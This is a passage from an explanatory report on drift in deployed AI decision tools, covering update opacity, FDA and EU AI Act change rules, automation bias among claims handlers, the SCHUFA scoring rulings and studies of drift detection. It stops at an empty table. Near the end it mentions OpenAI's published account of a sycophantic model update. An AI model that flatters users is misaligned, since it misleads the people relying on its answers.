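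Rollback means returning to the last good version. *Update Opacity* lists it, along with removal from service, among the usual responses to a monitoring alarm. Rollback works only if the supplier still offers the old version and the insurer has kept the instructions, thresholds and documents that went with that version. It doesn't change past decisions. But if the insurer logged the version behind each recommendation, the insurer can find the claims from the bad week and reopen them.

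Several of these steps depend on the supplier, so the contract matters. A careful insurer would ask for:

- notice of each update, early enough to run the regression test
- a description of what has changed
- access to the new version while the old one is still running
- a promise not to run live experiments on its handlers without consent

Urgent security fixes need an exception, with notice on the day instead of in advance. A small customer may not get these terms from a large supplier. The customer may then learn of a change only by regularly rerunning its fixed claims.

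### What users can know of an update

An update can pass every test and still surprise the people who use the tool. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term "update opacity" for cases where expert users cannot work out why the current version of a model gives a different output from the previous version for the same case. The more familiar complaint that AI systems are black boxes concerns a single version. A claims handler may have no idea how the old tool reached its answers and still know from experience that it flagged too many claims on older houses as suspicious. An update can make that knowledge wrong without the handler noticing.

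*Update Opacity*, by Hatherley and Andrea Ferrario, describes three ways this can happen. Perhaps nobody kept a usable record of the change. A record may exist where users cannot reach it in time, such as deep in technical documents. Or users may read it but be unable to act on it, as when a loan officer learns that retraining has shifted a model's weights.

The paper's main example is an invented AI system that helps emergency doctors decide whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer the patient to a specialist centre, or wait. After eight months, new software on the hospitals' scanners changes the images. The supplier retrains the model on recent cases, and its overall accuracy rises slightly. The retrained model recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients and gives different answers in some borderline cases. Four days later, a doctor who is unaware of these changes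 keeps a patient who needed a transfer under observation, and the patient deteriorates. The supplier can prove that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can prove that it trained its staff when the system arrived, but neither can show that the doctor knew how the system had changed.

Telling users about every update would not solve this, because they would soon stop reading the notices. The paper therefore proposes two sets of limits. The outer limits define acceptable functioning, and a system that crosses them needs reassessment, rollback or some other escalation. Within them, a smaller threshold determines when users must hear about a change. If m(t₀) is the list of measurements at the start and m(tᵢ) the same list after update i, the supplier informs users when

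Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε,

where Δ is a measure of the distance between the two lists and ε is the threshold. The simplest choice for Δ is the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose the insurer sets ε at 5 percentage points and tracks three measurements.

| | Approved version | First update | Second update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that are right | 90% | 90% | 91% |
| Claims that the tool flags | 20% | 21% | 22% |
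| Leak claims that the tool flags | 30% | 32% | 34% |
| Distance from previous version | – | 3 points | 4 points |
| Distance from approved version | – | 3 points | 7 points |

Neither update differs by more than 5 points from the version before it, but the second differs by 7 points from the approved version, so handlers should hear about it. Comparing each update with the approved version lets the rule catch small changes that add up. The rule counts improvements too, since a better tool can also disrupt habits.

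The notice users receive should depend on their job. The stroke doctors would see one line on the screen warning that transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may have changed, with a link to a summary. Auditors would get the full test results. The hospital would confirm that it had received the notice, so that an inquiry could later establish who knew what.

*Update Opacity* reports no trial of this design with users, and it leaves the choice of measurements and thresholds to each organisation. Because the design always compares the system with its starting point, once the system has moved past the threshold, every later update that leaves it there triggers another notice, even if the update changes almost nothing. Handlers who already know about the last change need to know what has changed since then, while the people who approved the tool need to know how far it has moved from what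 they approved. Keeping two reference versions, one for each purpose, would probably work better.

### Predetermined change control plans in the United States

Regulators of medical devices faced this problem early, because a maker that improves its device's software alters something they have already cleared. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of an AI-enabled device submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the changes the maker intends to make, how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and their likely impact. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The maker can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one.

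In effect, the regulator approves a range of future versions along with the first. The maker of a stroke tool might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, name the test set and the lowest acceptable accuracy for each age group, and assess the risk to patients if the retraining goes wrong. The plan would not cover extending the tool to children unless it mentioned them. The guidance also explains when a change still requires a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

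The FDA published a draft of the policy in April 2023 and a final version in 2024, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*. The FDA issued the current text in August 2025. Even without a legal duty, a board could use the same approach by approving a tool together with a list of permitted changes and the test that each must pass. However, this requires predicting the changes. A device maker knows roughly how it will retrain its own model, but an insurer can rarely predict what its supplier's next language model will be like.

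### "Substantial modification" in the EU AI Act

The AI Act reaches a similar result by defining the changes that require a new assessment. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, data and human oversight. As Schnurr explains, Article 3(23) treats a later change as a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not foresee or plan it and it either affects compliance with those requirements or changes the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. Article 43(4) then requires a new assessment, even if the system stays with its current user, according to the text of *Article 43.4* on the compliance site myctrl.tools. The article exempts changes in systems that keep learning after release, if the provider determined those changes in advance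 and documented them.

A company that substantially modifies somebody else's high-risk system legally becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties. In another of Schnurr's invented cases, a retailer buys a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department later uses the tool to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of candidates' videos. If the provider's first assessment did not anticipate any of this, the changes probably amount to a substantial modification. The answer is less clear if the department only lowers the score needed for the shortlist, or if the vendor only replaces the underlying language model. Much depends on how broad the first assessment was, and Schnurr notes that providers can choose this strategically. A broad assessment leaves room for later updates, though it presumably takes more evidence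 to support.

Parliament and Council amended the Act in July 2026. The amendments leave Article 3(23) and Article 43(4) unchanged but postpone the requirements that a conformity assessment checks. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the requirements apply to uses on the Act's high-risk list, such as hiring and education, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. They apply to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The home insurer's tool would probably fall outside the high-risk list, because the list's insurance entry covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies.

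The amended Article 111(2), reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the high-risk rules to systems already on the market before those dates only if they later undergo "significant changes in their designs". Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their designs do not change. A hiring tool that went on sale in 2026 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for as long as a private employer uses it and nobody changes its design significantly. Design drift brings such a tool under the rules, which follows from the view that a changed system is a new one, but this may also discourage suppliers from repairing old designs.

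The amendments also affect contracts. The provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its models or components must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply, and a breach can lead to a fine. The article does not specifically mention notice of updates, and an employer that only uses the system is not a party to that agreement. Schnurr finds that the Act contains little on how companies should tell one another about modifications, and that it places no direct duty on someone who modifies a system to inform its original provider. An employer that wants notice should still ask for it in its own contract.

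### The pace of updates

The obvious objection is that nobody could approve every update. Suppose the insurer has 40 AI systems, each updated once a month, and a full review takes two working days. Reviewing every update would take 960 working days a year, which is more than four full-time reviewers could do. A board that received 480 requests a year would soon approve them without reading them. Delay also does harm. If an update would remove 20 errors in every 1,000 claims and the insurer handles 2,000 claims a week, a six-week wait for a committee would result in 240 avoidable errors. Delaying a security fix leaves a known weakness open to attack.

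Schnurr makes a similar case against a broad reading of "substantial modification". Providers frequently update AI systems as part of building and maintaining them, and may hesitate to make improvements if each one could bring another round of compliance work. The paper belongs to a series that had support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow reading, although Schnurr states that the views are personal. Reviewing every change would still be a burden, whatever the companies' interests.

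Supporters of change control can reply by grading changes by their consequences. EU product guidance already does something like this. Schnurr notes that after a substantial modification a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that the change did not affect, and that the guidance on medical software gives examples of significant and insignificant changes. At the insurer, a correction to the instructions would need only a log entry if it altered no more answers than would vary by chance. A new model that changes 4% of recommendations and makes results no worse for any type of claim might need a manager's signature and a note to handlers. Giving the tool permission to pay claims by itself should trigger re-approval, however well it scored. Urgent fixes could go live at once and be regression-tested within days.

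To grade a change, somebody must judge its consequences, and that person is often the supplier or the manager who wants the update. The size of an edit is a poor guide, since one sentence in a language model's instructions can alter many answers. It is safer to grade by the results of the regression test, but these cover only the kinds of claim in the test set. Any grading scheme also lets small changes accumulate if each one falls below the threshold. Schnurr suggests that regulators consider a periodic check on whether a series of minor updates has become a substantial modification, but concedes that this would add to the compliance burden. An organisation that kept its baseline answers would have fairly little extra work, because it could run the same test and compare the results with the approved version instead of the last one.

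These additions answer most of the objection for a tool like the insurer's, which has a defined purpose and a baseline. It is harder to see how change control would apply to a general-purpose assistant. Schnurr gives the example of a company that licenses one for all its employees. The HR staff first use it to summarise CVs, and some later use it to compare candidates systematically. No initial assessment defined the assistant's purpose, so there is nothing to compare the new use with. Nobody has altered the model, the instructions or the settings, so the change log would be empty.

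## The view that drift is a change in how the output is used

That company's empty change log would be accurate, but the assistant's output now helps decide who gets an interview. Some people consider such a change in use the most serious kind of drift, because a system affects people only through what somebody does with its output. The model and the data can be stable while people start to treat the system's advice as the decision. US banking supervisors have long warned that even an accurate model is risky if a bank misuses it.

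Some arithmetic supports this view. Suppose the insurer's tool is wrong on 100 claims in every 1,000, and handlers catch 80 of those mistakes. Leaving aside any correct recommendations that they wrongly reject, 20 wrong decisions remain. If the handlers grow less careful and catch only 20 mistakes, there are 80 wrong decisions, although the tool is as accurate as before. If e is the tool's error rate and c is the catch rate, the share of wrong decisions is

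e × (1 − c).

The formula also implies that design drift and data drift do more harm when handlers check less. Suppose a bad update or a run of unusual claims doubles the tool's errors from 100 to 200 per 1,000 claims. This adds 20 wrong decisions if handlers catch 80% of the errors, and 80 if they catch only 20%.

### Procedural and operational continuity

Erpenbach, writing on a University of Oxford law blog, describes the problem as a gap between two kinds of continuity. A system has procedural continuity while its approval, documents and risk register entry remain in place. It has operational continuity while it still does the job that people reviewed. It can keep the first but lose the second when a supplier updates it or when staff build their work around its output. The directors remain accountable for the decision, but the system may no longer play the role they are answering for.

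Erpenbach's remedy is a periodic "functional continuity review", which checks whether the system still shapes the same decision, carries the same risk and falls under the same duty as when the organisation approved it. Ordinary controls establish only whether staff followed the required steps.

The insurer approved the tool for deciding whether a handler should look harder at a claim. If handlers now accept most recommendations at a glance, the tool in effect decides whether to pay, and the risk has grown because fewer people catch its mistakes. If the renewals team uses the output to choose which customers to drop, the duty has changed too, since refusing to renew a policy raises different legal questions from investigating a claim. Erpenbach recommends that the organisation record at each review whether the system's role is still the approved one, and that reports to the board name the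 decisions the system influences as well as its technical details.

The argument is persuasive about what can happen, but it rests on three brief examples from unnamed companies. Erpenbach also does not explain how to measure a system's role. Managers who describe the role from memory will probably describe the approved one, so somebody would have to watch the handlers work.

### New purposes, new users and heavier reliance

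Usage drift covers three processes, and an organisation has to look for each in a different place.

People can start using a system for a new purpose. In one of Erpenbach's examples, a company adopts a model to summarise documents and later uses it to rank or screen them, which exposes the company to different legal risks. The company learns little about the rankings by testing the summaries. Leaving an employment gap out of a summary may be harmless if a manager is about to read the whole CV, but the omission could matter a great deal in a ranking. An organisation can find out about new uses by asking people what they do with the output.

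A system can also gain new users while its purpose stays the same. Suppose the insurer gives the tool to a call centre that takes claims at weekends. In the trial, experienced handlers caught 80% of the tool's mistakes. Agents with two weeks' training may catch far fewer, in which case the trial results no longer describe how the tool and its users perform together. Access logs will usually show new users, but not those who receive the output from colleagues by email.

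Finally, the same people can rely more heavily on the system for the same purpose. The London School of Innovation's article *How AI adoption changes accountability across the organisation* (2025) describes a recruitment team that ranks candidates with a model "for convenience". Shortlists begin to match the model's preferences, and hiring managers stop questioning the order. In another example, a procurement team rarely grants exceptions to an automated risk score because the human route is slow. These are illustrations without data, but they show why heavier reliance is the hardest of the three changes to find. The stated purpose and the list of users stay the same. To detect the change, the organisation needs both its override rate and its catch rate.

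### Automation bias and complacency

Research on heavier reliance began with aircraft, ships and control rooms. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, distinguished ordinary use of automation from misuse (relying on it too much), disuse (neglecting it) and abuse. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a task without due regard for how this affects the people who work with the system.

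Misuse can lead to failures of monitoring or to biased decisions. Researchers often call the failure to monitor complacency, meaning that people check too little because they assume the system is working. In 1995 the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned. Because the crew did not intervene, the ship drifted off course for more than a day and ran aground.

Automation bias is the tendency to use a system's output as a shortcut instead of looking for information and weighing it. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who developed the idea in the 1990s, linked it to two types of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. A claims handler might miss a lapsed policy because the tool gave no warning. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice from the system, sometimes despite evidence against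 it. The handler might send an honest claim for investigation because the tool recommended it, even though a receipt in the file shows that the claim is valid.

Disuse commonly begins with false alarms. According to Parasuraman and Riley, these often occur because nobody considered how rare the problem was when setting the alarm. Suppose 20 claims in every 1,000 deserve investigation, and the tool flags 18 of them and 98 of the other 980. It is right on 90% of all claims, but 98 of the 116 it flags are fine, so handlers may learn to ignore the word "investigate". The same handlers may also learn to accept its recommendations to pay without looking, which is misuse, because 882 of those 884 recommendations are right.

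### Why reliance may grow

The first mechanism is learned trust. In the example above, a handler who checks every recommendation to pay will find a mistake about once in 442 files. At 20 minutes a file, finding one takes 147 hours, or about four working weeks. Most people would stop checking sooner. The tool also looks better to handlers than it is, because the insurer rarely reopens a claim it has paid, and a wrong recommendation that nobody catches looks the same to them as a right one.

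Time pressure adds to this, so data drift that brings in more claims can cause usage drift. Suppose 19 handlers can give 20 minutes to each of 2,000 claims a week. If storms bring 3,000 claims, they have about 13 minutes for each. They will probably cut the checking first, because customers notice a late payment but not a skipped check. Handlers may not resume the checking when the queue shrinks.

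Disagreeing with the tool also takes effort and risks blame. Accepting a recommendation may take one click, while rejecting it requires a written reason. Colleagues can blame the tool if a handler accepts bad advice, but a handler who rejects good advice can defend the decision only by citing their own judgement. Suppose a handler expects four times as much blame for a mistaken rejection as for a mistaken acceptance. If p is the probability that the tool is wrong, rejecting its advice is safer only when p > 4(1 − p), or p > 80%. A handler who is 70% sure that the tool is wrong will therefore still accept its advice. Better training in spotting mistakes would not help, because this handler already thinks the tool is probably wrong.

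Staff cuts can then make the habit permanent. If managers see that the work gets done quickly and cut the team from 19 to seven, each claim gets about seven minutes even in a normal week. The procedure may still require handlers to read every file, but they no longer have time. Parasuraman and Riley would probably call the cut abuse, which they say can promote both misuse and disuse.

These mechanisms give good reasons to expect reliance to grow, but only measurements over time can establish whether it does. Parasuraman and Riley note that trust, workload and risk interact, and that people differ so much that their use of automation is hard to predict.

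### Practical drift and the normalization of deviance

Individual habits do not explain why a whole organisation fails to notice drift. Two accident studies from before the current generation of AI offer explanations.

Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) examines how two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing all 26 people on board. Snook uses the term "practical drift" to describe how everyday practice slowly moves away from written procedure. Each group adapts the rules to its own work, usually for sensible reasons, while assuming that the other groups still follow them. Helicopter crews, for instance, had long used a different radio frequency from the fighters in the same airspace. The adaptations caused little trouble until the groups suddenly had to depend on one another.

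Something similar could happen at the insurer. Handlers skim files because they assume the supplier tests its updates thoroughly, and the supplier tests them lightly because it assumes handlers read the files. The board relies on both, and the arrangement works only until the supplier releases a bad update.

Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes a process that happens openly. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers had found damage to the booster rocket seals on several shuttle flights, although the design did not allow for any such damage. Each time, they analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and treated that judgement as the starting point for the next flight. Vaughan calls this the "normalization of deviance". At the insurer, a manager might allow handlers to skip files for claims under £500, see no complaints, and raise the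 limit to £1,000 and then £2,000.

The difference between the two affects what a board should do. If practice has drifted without anyone noticing, finding out may be enough to prompt a correction. If managers know about the change and consider it normal, another report from them will not help, and the board needs a comparison with the original approval or an outsider's opinion. Both books work backwards from a disaster, so they show how organisations can drift but not how often they do so without harm.

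### The SCHUFA judgment

The question of when advice counts as a decision has also arisen in EU data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, supplies banks with scores that estimate how likely a consumer is to repay a loan. A woman known in the case as OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her after a lender turned her down. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the weightings secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

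The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected that defence in *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), after a court in Wiesbaden asked it how to interpret Article 22 of the GDPR. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases where a consumer's score was too low. The CJEU held that when a score plays such "a determining role", producing it is itself an automated decision. The GDPR prohibits such a decision unless it is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The CJEU wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency that understood the score would have no duty to explain it, and the bank would generally be unable to do so.

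A comment on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that this conclusion depends on a factual finding about how banks behave. The same reasoning could apply to drift, though the judgment does not discuss change over time. If banks gradually stopped considering anything but the score, it would at some point become a decision in law, even if SCHUFA never changed its formula. A supplier's legal position can therefore change because of changes in its customers' habits that it may be unable to see.

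German courts soon disagreed about how to prove a determining role. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* reports that a court in Leipzig considered an abstract risk sufficient. A court in Bayreuth presumed a determining role from SCHUFA's position in the credit market, left SCHUFA to disprove it and awarded the claimant €3,000. Higher regional courts wanted evidence about the individual refusal. The one in Munich, for example, found no right to an injunction unless the claimant could point to a decision that rested decisively on the score (OLG München, *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring*, 2025).

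Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA's scores on 21 October 2026. In the critical commentary *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, Hubrig (2026) explains that courts will now presume the score was decisive if a refusal follows soon after SCHUFA sends it, so applicants no longer need a bank's internal records to make their case. But they can demand details of the calculation only after the score has had a real effect on a contract, which Hubrig considers too late. The court sent four cases back to Dresden for a new hearing, according to ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026), and Hesse (2026) notes in *SCHUFA vor Gericht* that SCHUFA need not disclose anything further for now. A new German provision on scoring took effect on 20 November. When it was still a proposal, PayTechLaw wrote that it aimed to give scores a specific legal basis, but left open whether it would satisfy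 EU law.

The principle has also spread beyond banks. datenschutz-notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* describes an Austrian case from September 2025 in which an energy supplier confirmed a customer's online application and then rejected it within about a minute. The data protection authority found that no human had taken part in the decision and that a score from the credit agency KSV1870 had been decisive. It barred KSV1870 from calculating and passing on the customer's scores for such automated decisions without consent.

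The home insurer runs its tool itself, so its case would depend more on whether the handlers' review is real. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) compares several rulings on this question. In 2021 a Portuguese university planned to use software that scored each student in an online exam for likely cheating, with professors deciding whether to investigate. The Portuguese authority still treated the plan as automated decision-making. It reasoned that, without guidance on how to interpret the scores, professors might end up routinely approving the system's verdicts. In effect, the authority was predicting usage drift and would not rely on the professors to resist it. The same year, the Spanish authority found that Caixabank staff exercised independent judgement when they used customer profiles to make credit decisions, so Article 22 did not apply. It still fined the bank €6 million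 in total for relying on invalid consent and telling customers too little about the profiling.

Mike concludes that human review counts only if the reviewer has criteria for interpreting the output, the authority to depart from it and a practical opportunity to use that authority. The insurer's handlers might have met that test at approval, when they had 20 minutes per file, and might fail it with seven. Even if they fail it, Article 22 applies only if a recommendation to investigate affects the claimant seriously enough.

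### When heavier reliance is justified

Managers may find it perverse to treat growing reliance on the tool as drift. The insurer bought the tool to save the handlers' time, and the purchase has failed if they still read every file as closely as before. If handlers working alone would get 15% of claims wrong and the tool gets 10% wrong, customers are also better off when handlers simply accept its recommendations. On this argument, a falling override rate is a success, and treating it as drift would penalise the insurer for using the tool as intended.

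The best reply is that reliance should follow evidence of reliability. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, what people do. A handler may distrust the tool and still follow it because the queue is long. Raees and Papangelis adopt a definition under which reliance is appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. People over-rely when they accept incorrect advice and under-rely when they reject correct advice.

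Under this definition, the override rate is a poor guide by itself. Suppose two teams each receive 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and each team rejects 100.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 80 | 10 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 20 | 90 |
| Correct decisions out of 1,000 | 960 | 820 |

Both teams have an override rate of 10%. The tool would have been right 900 times without help. Team A improves on that result, while Team B makes it worse. LSI makes the related point that a rising override rate may mean that the model is getting worse or only that staff do not trust it.

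Appropriate reliance is hard to produce, though. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured it objectively. Interventions meant to improve it helped in seven, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the studies used novices, so the results may not apply to experienced claims handlers. The definition may also be too strict. If handlers cannot tell which small claims the tool gets wrong, making them study every one adds work without improving the decisions.

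For such claims, the insurer could decide openly to rely on the tool. It might ask its best handlers to re-examine a random sample of 300 recommendations on small storm claims. If they found no mistakes, the insurer could be about 95% confident that the true error rate was below 1%, provided the handlers would have recognised a mistake. The board could then approve automatic payment up to a set amount, after checking that the law allows it, and managers could give handlers more time for difficult files. The flood claims need separate evidence because the trial contained very few floods, though handlers may accept the tool's recommendations on them just as readily.

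## Does a measured change mean worse results?

Research since 2022 has found that measured change is linked to worse results, but only loosely. Some large shifts in the data did no measurable harm, while some changes in how hospitals recorded or ordered tests did a good deal of harm. Suppliers have also released bad updates that their own testing failed to catch.

### False alarms and missed harm

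A monitor can raise an alarm when the tool works as well as before (a false alarm), or fail to raise one when results get worse (missed harm).

Some false alarms come from chance, as the PSI's did on small samples in Singh's experiment. Others come from a real change that doesn't affect accuracy. If more of the insurer's customers start to claim online, a monitor will detect the change, but the tool may handle their claims as well as before. No statistical correction can remove this kind of false alarm, because the data really have changed.

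Harm can go unnoticed because the detector is weak. When Singh raised the ages in the data by 5 to 20 years, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gave an alarm on up to 90% of the days with drift. A detector that trains a classifier to tell old cases from new ones gave an alarm on at most 46%. Singh did not measure accuracy, so it is unclear how many of the missed shifts would have mattered. Harm can also go unnoticed because the monitor tracks the wrong thing, as when a court ruling changes the right answers but the monitor tracks only the claims.

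### Data shifts with and without harm

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) ran an early large test in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. They paired four standard types of prediction model with 32 datasets on weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. For each of the 128 pairs they simulated 20,000 launches, training the model on one year of data and testing it at a random later date. They then divided the model's mean squared error at that date by its error at launch. Although they chose datasets without abrupt changes and models that predicted well at first, performance got worse with age in 91% of the pairs.

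This supports checking performance regularly, but gives little support for relying on data drift as the warning. Some models kept almost the same error for several years even though their data drifted. On one dataset, a neural network predicted well for about a year and then failed badly, while a simpler linear model stayed accurate. Vela and colleagues conclude that data drift alone can neither explain a model's failure nor show when to retrain it. Their models were small and forecast numbers, so the 91% figure does not apply to a tool that uses a language model to read insurance claims.

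COVID-19 let researchers study a sudden shift that was real rather than simulated. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays that a Canadian hospital group took between 2016 and 2020. Their model looked for 14 conditions, and they measured its accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who has a condition above a random patient who does not. A detector that compared images and outputs with earlier ones picked up the first wave of COVID-19 after some delay, but the model's AUROC hardly changed.

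The shift may have been harmless, which is the simplest reading, or the measure of accuracy may have been at fault. A program extracted the "right answers" from radiologists' written reports, and nobody checked the X-rays by hand. Kore and colleagues warn that a shift in the data can distort such programs too. The AUROC was also an average over all the conditions. When the researchers simulated a change in the mix of hospital sites, averaged scores moved by less than 3%, while scores for some individual conditions moved more. A stable average during the pandemic is therefore only moderate evidence that the model still worked for every type of patient.

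More recent studies have found clearer examples of harmless shifts. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested models that read a table of past cases and predict new ones without further training. They classed seven of the shifts in their 14 datasets as benign. In one of these, accuracy improved even though the inputs had changed a lot. The researchers chose the datasets as a benchmark, so an insurer should not assume that half of its own alarms will be harmless.

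A case from ordinary operations also suggests that a measured change need not mean worse results. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health provider, uses a model to choose which chronically ill patients nurses should contact. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that Clalit's monitoring detected a real shift in the results of a blood test for the enzyme LDH. Clalit then ran the model on past data at three-month intervals, with and without a correction for the shift. According to the paper, the drift could have affected the final score if it had occurred in a more important feature, which implies that it made little difference here.

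Other shifts in hospital data have worsened a model's performance. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to simulate the use of a model that predicts death within two weeks. Their detector, which did not use outcomes, found shifts when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, and the model's AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory diseases. The detector found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of a third blood test.

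Subasri and colleagues also trained a model on community hospitals and moved it to academic ones. For patients aged 65 or over, both of their main measures of accuracy fell. For younger patients, whether accuracy fell depended on the measure used. The AUROC rose by 0.07, but the other measure, which depends more on how many of the flagged patients really die, fell by 0.26.

Even a change in record-keeping can affect results. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, studied 239,246 admissions to a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019, a period when American hospitals switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 diagnosis codes. The researchers trained models on each year's data to predict deaths in hospital, then tested them on every other year's. The models generally did better on years from their own coding period. A comparison of the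 inputs alone split the years at about the same point, and the match was statistically significant. But the study had only 12 yearly batches and one main break, and anonymisation had blurred the dates by up to a year. It is good evidence that a monitor could have detected this change, but not that monitoring usually predicts harm.

### Separating harmful shifts from harmless ones

The LDH case and the Toronto blood tests suggest that the size of a shift matters less than how the model uses the feature that shifted. The insurer could use Clalit's method when an alarm goes off. Suppose repair estimates have risen by 15%. The insurer runs 1,000 recent claims through the tool, then runs them again with the estimates reduced to last year's level. If four recommendations change, the alarm needs little further work, but if 120 change, experienced handlers should re-examine them. The comparison cannot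 show which recommendations are right, but it leaves far fewer files to read.

Some researchers are trying to build detectors that respond directly to harm. Nguyen and colleagues' method, CALD, briefly retrains the last part of a model to stay right on a set of known cases while giving different answers on the new ones. If the new cases resemble the known ones, these aims conflict, and the model makes more errors on the known cases. If the model's answers on the new cases are uncertain, they can change with little added error on the known cases. CALD therefore raises an alarm when the error on the known cases stays unusually low.

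The method decides what is unusually low by repeating the exercise on batches that have not shifted. With 99 such batches and a 5% threshold, the chance of an alarm when nothing has changed is at most 6%. In the tests, CALD caught harmful shifts at least as well as 15 other methods and made the best trade-off on harmless ones. The 6% guarantee does not cover those comparisons, because the researchers chose some of the settings using data they knew had shifted. The method also needs access to the inside of the model, which an insurer that rents a language model rarely has.

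False alarms waste time, and they can also make results worse if an organisation responds by retraining. Vaquet and Hinder (2026), in *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?*, generated streams of artificial data, each with one sudden change in the right answers. Every alarm reset the model, which then had to learn again from new cases. More false alarms went with more errors in 26 of the 36 combinations of model, detector and data, and with fewer errors in only two. A detector helped when the change was severe. When the change was mild, a model that simply kept learning did about as well as one with a perfect detector. Runs in which a real detector correctly found a mild change had more errors than runs with no detector.

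Vaquet and Hinder explain that the experiments used only artificial data because sudden changes in such data cause the largest losses. In an earlier 2026 study by Hinder and others, errors on real datasets rose only slightly after drift.

Checking results by hand can miss harm too, if the sample is out of date. Suppose 90% of claims arrive online and 10% by phone, and the tool is wrong on 5% of online claims and 30% of phone claims. Each month, handlers re-examine 90 online claims and 10 phone claims and find seven or eight mistakes. The insurer then takes over a rival with older customers, and half of all claims now come by phone. The error rate has risen from 7.5% to 17.5%, but handlers who keep the old 90/10 split will still find seven or eight mistakes. Kore and colleagues give a similar example from a hospital. Data monitoring doesn't measure accuracy, but it is valuable here because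 it would reveal that the sample no longer matches the incoming claims.

Many organisations may have neither kind of check. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a study in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after launch.

### ChatGPT in 2023: behaviour and ability

A change to the system may change its answers without making the model less capable. The best-known dispute about this concerns GPT-4, which in 2023 was the strongest model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. By that summer, many users were complaining that it had got worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same tasks to the March and June versions. In their first draft, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. On 50 programming exercises, the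 share of its answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published within days, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected that every number in the first test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so a change in the model's habitual guess looked like a loss of mathematical ability. On the programming exercises, the June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running directly. The researchers had not tested whether the code itself was correct. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the study had measured a change in behaviour (what a model does with a given prompt), not a loss of ability (what it can do with a suitable one).

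The objection to the first draft was right, and Chen, Zaharia and Zou then revised the test to include numbers that were not prime. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%, which is about what guessing would achieve. They attributed part of the fall to the June version being less likely to work through a problem step by step when asked. If they are right, a different prompt might have recovered some of the lost accuracy, so the revised result is still hard to classify.

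The distinction matters to an organisation that uses a model mainly because it affects the choice of remedy. If the insurer's software accepts only the single word "investigate" and the new version writes it in bold with an explanation, the software may fail on every claim, however able the model is. A change in the instructions could fix that in an afternoon. If the model can no longer recognise a forged receipt, new instructions may not help, and the insurer needs the old version or another supplier. By running a regression test on its own claims, the insurer would have found either problem on the first day, whereas the outside researchers published about five weeks after the June version appeared.

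### Bad updates in 2025 and 2026

Suppliers have since published their own accounts of changes that went wrong. OpenAI described one in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described others in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), the second of which is about its tool for programmers.

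| Incident | What changed | Who raised the alarm | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
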